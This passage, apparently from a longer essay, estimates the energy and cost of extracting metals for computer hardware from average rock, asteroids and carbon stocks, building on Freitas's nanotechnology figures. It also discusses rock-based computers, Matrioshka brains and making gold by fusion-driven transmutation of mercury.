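Only the yearly tonnage of rock is wrong. Freitas may have used the average density of the whole Earth, which is about twice that of ordinary rock because of the iron core. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the figures for gold and electricity both follow from the correct tonnage.

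The refinery would process its own weight in rock every 30 seconds, which is ambitious. But a refinery ten times as heavy would use the same energy per tonne of rock, so the conclusion doesn't depend on its size.

It depends much more on the 3 megajoules per kilogram. Splitting silica, the most common material in rock, into separate atoms takes about 31 megajoules per kilogram, so the refinery would have to recover roughly nine-tenths of that energy as the atoms formed new bonds. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes Drexler's estimates of the energy needed to build carbon products, which range from 0.1 megajoules per kilogram for nearly reversible methods to 100 for methods not designed to save energy. If the same range applies to rock, the energy needed could be 30 times lower or higher.

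The thermodynamic minimum for separating a kilogram of gold from average rock is 0.08 kilowatt-hours, far less than the roughly 270 million the refinery would use. Nearly all of the refinery's energy goes into handling the other atoms in the rock, three billion for each atom of gold. A process that removed the gold and left the rest of the rock alone could use much less energy. Miners already do this when they dissolve gold out of crushed ore with cyanide, though that works only where the liquid can reach the gold.

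In 2000 an ounce of gold was worth about $300, so the refinery would have needed rock 3,000 times as rich to cover its electricity. Such rock contains about 9,300 parts per billion of gold, similar to the ore that miners were already digging. Gold is now much more expensive, at over $100,000 per kilogram according to Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*. At that price the refinery would still lose money on ordinary rock, but it would roughly break even on mine tailings, which Freitas says contain about 1,000 parts per billion. However, a year's new tailings hold only about 100 tonnes of gold, compared with the 3,300 tonnes that mines produce each year.

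Freitas also calculated that all the energy humanity used at the time, about 10 terawatts, would be enough to extract 300 tonnes of gold a year from ordinary rock. Today's 20 terawatts would be enough for about 650 tonnes, a fifth of what mines produce. Seawater is no better as a source. Freitas puts its gold content at 0.05 parts per billion, but more careful measurements have found less than a thousandth of that.

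### The same refinery for computer metals

The calculation works for any element:

energy per kilogram of metal = 3 megajoules ÷ crustal abundance

For gallium, at 19 ppm, that is 3 ÷ 0.000019 = 158,000 megajoules, or about 44,000 kilowatt-hours. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, this energy would cost $4,400, while Schnebele gives an average US import price for gallium of $580 in 2025.

| Metal | Crustal abundance (ppm) | Kilowatt-hours per kg | Electricity cost per kg | Market price per kg |
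|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 60 | 14,000 | $1,400 | $12.50 (November 2026) |
| Gallium | 19 | 44,000 | $4,400 | $580 (2025) |
| Hafnium | 4 | 210,000 | $21,000 | $3,800 (2025) |
| Germanium | 1.4 | 600,000 | $60,000 | $5,380 (October 2025) |
| Indium | 0.05 to 0.25 | 3 to 17 million | $330,000 to $1.7 million | $380 (2025) |
| Gold | 0.0031 | 270 million | $27 million | $100,000 (2025) |

Every metal would cost more than its market price. The gap is largest for indium, which would cost roughly 900 to 4,400 times its market price, because smelters get it from zinc residues that are far richer in indium than average rock. Gallium and hafnium would come closest to their market prices. At the 2026 prices of $3,350 for gallium and about $14,000 for hafnium, the refinery would break even on them if electricity cost about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the refinery used only 0.1 megajoules per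 kilogram of rock, gallium, hafnium and germanium would cost less than their 2025 prices, but copper, indium and gold would not.

A sensible builder would start with richer material. Zircon is about 1.1 per cent hafnium, so the same refinery would need only 76 kilowatt-hours, or less than $8 of electricity, to extract a kilogram of hafnium from it. The electricity to extract gallium from bauxite would still cost about $1,700 per kilogram.

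An AI that ran its own mines and power stations might care little about prices, and could instead compare the energy needed to extract the metals with the energy needed to run the hardware. An accelerator with its share of a server and cooling uses about 8,800 kilowatt-hours a year. If the metals came from average rock, extracting half a gram of gallium for it would take 22 kilowatt-hours, and 0.4 grams of hafnium would take 83. The gold in an A100 would take about 11,000 kilowatt-hours and its copper 19,000. The 39 kilograms of copper in the data centre around it would take more than 500,000, enough to run the accelerator for about 60 years. Copper is the cheapest of these metals per kilogram, but builders use so much of it that it would account for most of the extraction energy.

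### When the builder wants the rest of the rock

These costs assume that the refinery keeps one metal and discards the rest. A builder who takes rock apart to get silicon, aluminium and oxygen gets the rare elements from the same process. In Freitas's figures, platinum makes up 37 parts per billion of the crust and is priced slightly above gold, so the rock the refinery processes each year would hold about 14 times as much value in platinum as in gold.

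Aluminium matters far more. The 10,500 tonnes of rock contain about 850 tonnes of it. Sorting the rock takes about 10,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of aluminium. Turning the aluminium into metal takes at least another 8,600, because it is tightly bound to oxygen. The total is about a quarter more than the 15,000 a present-day smelter uses.

At $2,500 a tonne, the aluminium would be worth about $2.1 million, while the electricity would cost about $1.6 million. The rock also contains about 630 kilograms of copper, 200 of gallium, 40 of hafnium and 15 of germanium, plus the ounce of gold. Collecting these would require extra machinery but wouldn't add to the cost of taking the rock apart.

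The drawback, which gallium buyers also face with bauxite, is that the elements arrive in the rock's proportions. Once a builder has used the gold that comes with its aluminium, each further gram requires processing rock for gold alone, and Freitas's full cost applies again. This happens when the product contains a larger share of the element than the rock does.

The next table makes the comparison for an A100 with an aluminium heatsink, which would weigh about 590 grams. It adds 30 indium phosphide lasers and the gallium in the power supply, and assumes that a molecular factory wastes nothing.

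| Element | Share of product (ppm) | Share of rock (ppm) | Product's share ÷ rock's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium | 1 | 3 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Gallium | 8 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Indium | 2.5 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 10 to 50 |
| Copper | 127,000 | 60 | 2,100 |
| Gold | 72 | 0.003 to 0.004 | about 20,000 |

Hafnium and gallium have ratios below one, so they could never run out first, and their high cost in the refinery table would rarely matter. Copper and gold have ratios far above one. Indium's ratio is above one by less, and it would drop below one if the builder used one or two lasers per accelerator instead of 30 and the higher estimates of indium's abundance are right.

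The favourable results for hafnium and gallium hold only if almost no metal is wasted. Factories today lose at least 90 per cent of both metals, and losses that high would put both above the line.

### How far carbon goes

Carbon computers would avoid nearly all of these metals, but the crust contains very little carbon. Freitas's paper on ecophagy, the conversion of living things into machines by runaway replicators, gives a figure of 320 ppm, and other estimates go up to about 2,000 ppm. If a product is 90 per cent carbon, only 0.04 to 0.2 per cent of average rock can become that product.

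Most of the carbon is not in average rock, however. The table gives Freitas's estimates of the main stocks.

| Source | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Oil | 100 to 300 |
| Air | 520 |
| Living things | 1,100 |
| Coal | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Methane under the sea floor | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea | 38,000 |
| Carbonate rocks | about 10 million |

The figure for air is about a third too low, apparently because Freitas treated carbon dioxide's share of the air by volume as a share by mass. Corrected for this and updated for today's higher concentration, the figure is about 900 billion tonnes of carbon. Later estimates for living things and undersea methane are mostly lower than Freitas's, while those for carbonate rocks are often several times higher. In both his figures and the later ones, carbonates contain far more carbon than everything else in the table.

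Pure limestone is 12 per cent carbon, so about 13 per cent of its mass could become a product that is 90 per cent carbon. Limestone would also take much less energy to process than average rock. Driving the carbon dioxide out of limestone takes about 15 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and turning the gas into diamond takes about 33 more, for a total of 13 kilowatt-hours. Sorting average rock to get the same kilogram would take between 400 and 2,600 kilowatt-hours.

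On Earth, waste heat would limit mechanical computers long before carbon did. The air alone holds enough carbon for about 700 million billion mechanical equivalents of an A100, even if each weighed 1.4 grams, a million times as much as its bare logic. At 0.2 watts each, they would give off about 140,000 terawatts of heat, about 80 per cent as much as the 175,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth. About 2,300 terawatts would be enough to match the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and computers made from less than 2 per cent of the air's carbon would give off that much.

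Freitas found a similar limit for replicators that live on air and sunlight. Once machines a couple of micrometres across had used about 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the air, they would shade one another, and their numbers would stop growing exponentially. He assumed that such machines could be made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) doubted this, because most of the larger designs at the time also needed some heavier atoms.

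Freitas's own element tables support that doubt. They list three of the molecular machine parts designed by 2000. The one closest to the assumption, a fine-positioning device, is 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and the rest is silicon, sulphur and fluorine. The other two, a gas pump and a gear, contain more than twice as much silicon as carbon, along with phosphorus and 8 per cent sulphur.

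Which element would run short depends on what the machines consume. Living matter is 23 per cent carbon but only 0.2 per cent sulphur, so Freitas calculated that a lack of sulphur could make replicators in the biosphere take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves. If the replicators consumed ordinary rock and took nitrogen from the air, all three designs would run out of carbon first. Designers could probably use less sulphur, since these parts were early designs that nobody had tried to match to a particular source of atoms.

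### Computers made of rock

A builder who wanted to use most of a planet would need materials closer to the planet's own composition. Freitas mentions sapphire (aluminium oxide), boron nitride and titanium carbide as possible alternatives to diamond. Boron nitride would be a poor choice, because Freitas puts boron at only 3 ppm of the crust. Titanium carbide is a fifth carbon by mass, so it would still quickly use up the carbon in ordinary rock.

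The table gives the largest share of each of three bodies of matter that could become each material, based on textbook compositions. The figure for carbon in the whole Earth is very uncertain because nobody knows how much carbon the core contains.

| Material | Average crust | Whole Earth | Carbon-rich asteroid | Heat conduction compared with copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent carbon | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1% | 4% | 5 times |
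| Silicon carbide | 0.1–0.7% | 0.2% | 12% | about the same |
| Sapphire | 15% | 3% | 2% | a tenth |
| Silica | 59% | 34% | 23% | less than a hundredth |

The same amount of carbon makes three times as much silicon carbide as diamond, and silicon carbide still conducts heat well. Far more of the crust could be turned into silica or sapphire, but both perform worse. A mechanical signal travels at about 10 kilometres per second in sapphire and 6 in silica, compared with 17 in diamond, so the same mechanism would have to be smaller or slower. Both materials also conduct heat poorly. The chemistry is also less developed, since Freitas and Merkle's set of molecular tools builds only diamond and nanotubes.

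Besides the insulators silica and sapphire, rock supplies silicon for transistors and aluminium for wires. If a computer were 60 per cent silica, 30 per cent silicon and 10 per cent aluminium, nearly half of the average crust could be turned into computers before silicon ran out. These computers would perform worse than today's best chips, because thin silicon dioxide gates would leak even if every atom were perfectly placed.

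Combining the two approaches would probably work better. The builder could reserve carbon for the logic, where stiffness and small size matter most, and use silica, aluminium and iron for supports, pipes, cables and casings. If only 1 per cent of the machine had to be carbon, the crust's carbon would be enough to convert 3 to 20 per cent of the rock.

### Asteroids and shells around a star

Carbon is more common in some asteroids than in the Earth's crust. NASA's samples from the asteroid Bennu are more than 4 per cent carbon, at least 20 times the crust's share. The whole asteroid belt weighs about 2.4 billion billion tonnes. If 3 per cent of that is carbon, the belt contains around 70 million billion tonnes of carbon, several times Freitas's estimate for the Earth's carbonate rocks.

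The futurist Robert Bradbury proposed using matter on this scale for a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells of computers around a star. Each shell would run on the heat given off by the one inside it. A single shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have an area of about 280 billion trillion square metres. The belt's carbon, spread over that shell, would amount to a quarter of a gram per square metre, or a diamond film 70 nanometres thick.

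That could be enough carbon for the logic. Each square metre would receive about 1,360 watts of sunlight. If all of it became usable power, it could run about 6,800 of the mechanical processors at 0.2 watts each, whose bare logic would together weigh 10 milligrams. The belt has enough carbon to supply about 25 times that mass per square metre. Collectors, cooling and memory would need much more mass, and would have to be made largely from the belt's silicon, iron, magnesium and oxygen.

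More efficient computers could make carbon the limit instead of energy. Reversible gates could in principle do far more computation with the same sunlight, so the builder could use far more logic.

Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes an idea by Laughlin, Adams and colleagues for computers made from the carbon-rich material that condenses in the winds of ageing giant stars. The winds would carry the material outward over thousands of years. Such a computer would avoid the shortage of carbon in rock, but a civilisation would have to build it around another star or wait billions of years for the Sun to become a giant.

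### Making one element from another

Nuclear reactions are the one way around a fixed supply of atoms. Rutkowski and colleagues propose making gold in power plants that fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion releases a very energetic neutron, and the process uses it as follows:

1. The neutron hits an atom of mercury-198, which makes up about a tenth of natural mercury, and knocks out one of its neutrons.
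2. The atom becomes mercury-197. Half of any amount of this isotope turns into gold-197, the ordinary stable form, in about 64 hours.
3. Lithium absorbs many of the two neutrons now available and produces new tritium for the plant.

The third step explains why the gold could be cheap. Each fusion uses up one tritium atom and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons always escape or hit the wrong material. Every such plant therefore needs a material that multiplies neutrons, usually beryllium, lead or lithium. Mercury could multiply neutrons and produce gold at the same time.

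In simulations, a plant producing 1.5 gigawatts of heat made nearly 3 tonnes of gold a year and still bred enough tritium. At $100,000 per kilogram, the gold would be worth slightly more than the electricity. Rutkowski and colleagues work for Marathon Fusion, which would profit from the idea. Nobody has yet built a fusion plant that supplies electricity. The gold would start out slightly radioactive. It would need about 7 years to qualify for the mildest class of US nuclear waste, 14 to need no radioactive label, and 18 for an ounce to become less radioactive than a banana.

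Producing as much gold as the world's mines would take about 1.65 terawatts of fusion heat, roughly a twelfth of the energy humanity uses. The supply of mercury would be a more immediate problem. The simulated plant holds 622 tonnes of mercury-198, which would have to be extracted from about 6,000 tonnes of natural mercury. Rutkowski and colleagues estimate that 14,000 tonnes of mercury could become available within ten years, enough for two such plants, which would together produce about 6 tonnes of gold a year. They suggest that very compact fusion designs might need less than 6 tonnes of mercury-198 each, so the same supply could fill more than 200 of them.

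The mercury in ordinary rock would not help much. By Freitas's figures, such rock contains 67 parts per billion of mercury, so it contains only 6.7 parts per billion of mercury-198, compared with 3.1 of gold. Converting all the mercury-198 to gold would therefore about triple the gold supply. Rutkowski and colleagues note that the heavier mercury isotopes could also become gold after losing several neutrons. That would raise the supply perhaps twentyfold, but it would use many more neutrons.

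Similar reactions could make other elements. *Mapping the Transmutation Landscape Enabled by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Power Plants* describes a search through all available target isotopes for routes to precious metals, materials for nuclear batteries, and useful radioactive isotopes. Gallium could come from zinc-68, which turns into gallium-69 after absorbing a neutron. But zinc-68 makes up only about 13 ppm of the crust, less than gallium, so converting all of it would still not double the gallium supply.

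The number of neutrons also limits production. A gigawatt of fusion heat produces about 11 billion billion billion neutrons a year. If each one made an atom of the desired metal, the yearly output would be 1.3 tonnes of gallium, 2.1 of indium or 1.2 of copper. Those are useful amounts of gallium and indium, but a one-gigawatt AI data centre contains about 39,000 tonnes of copper, which would take the same plant more than 30,000 years to make.
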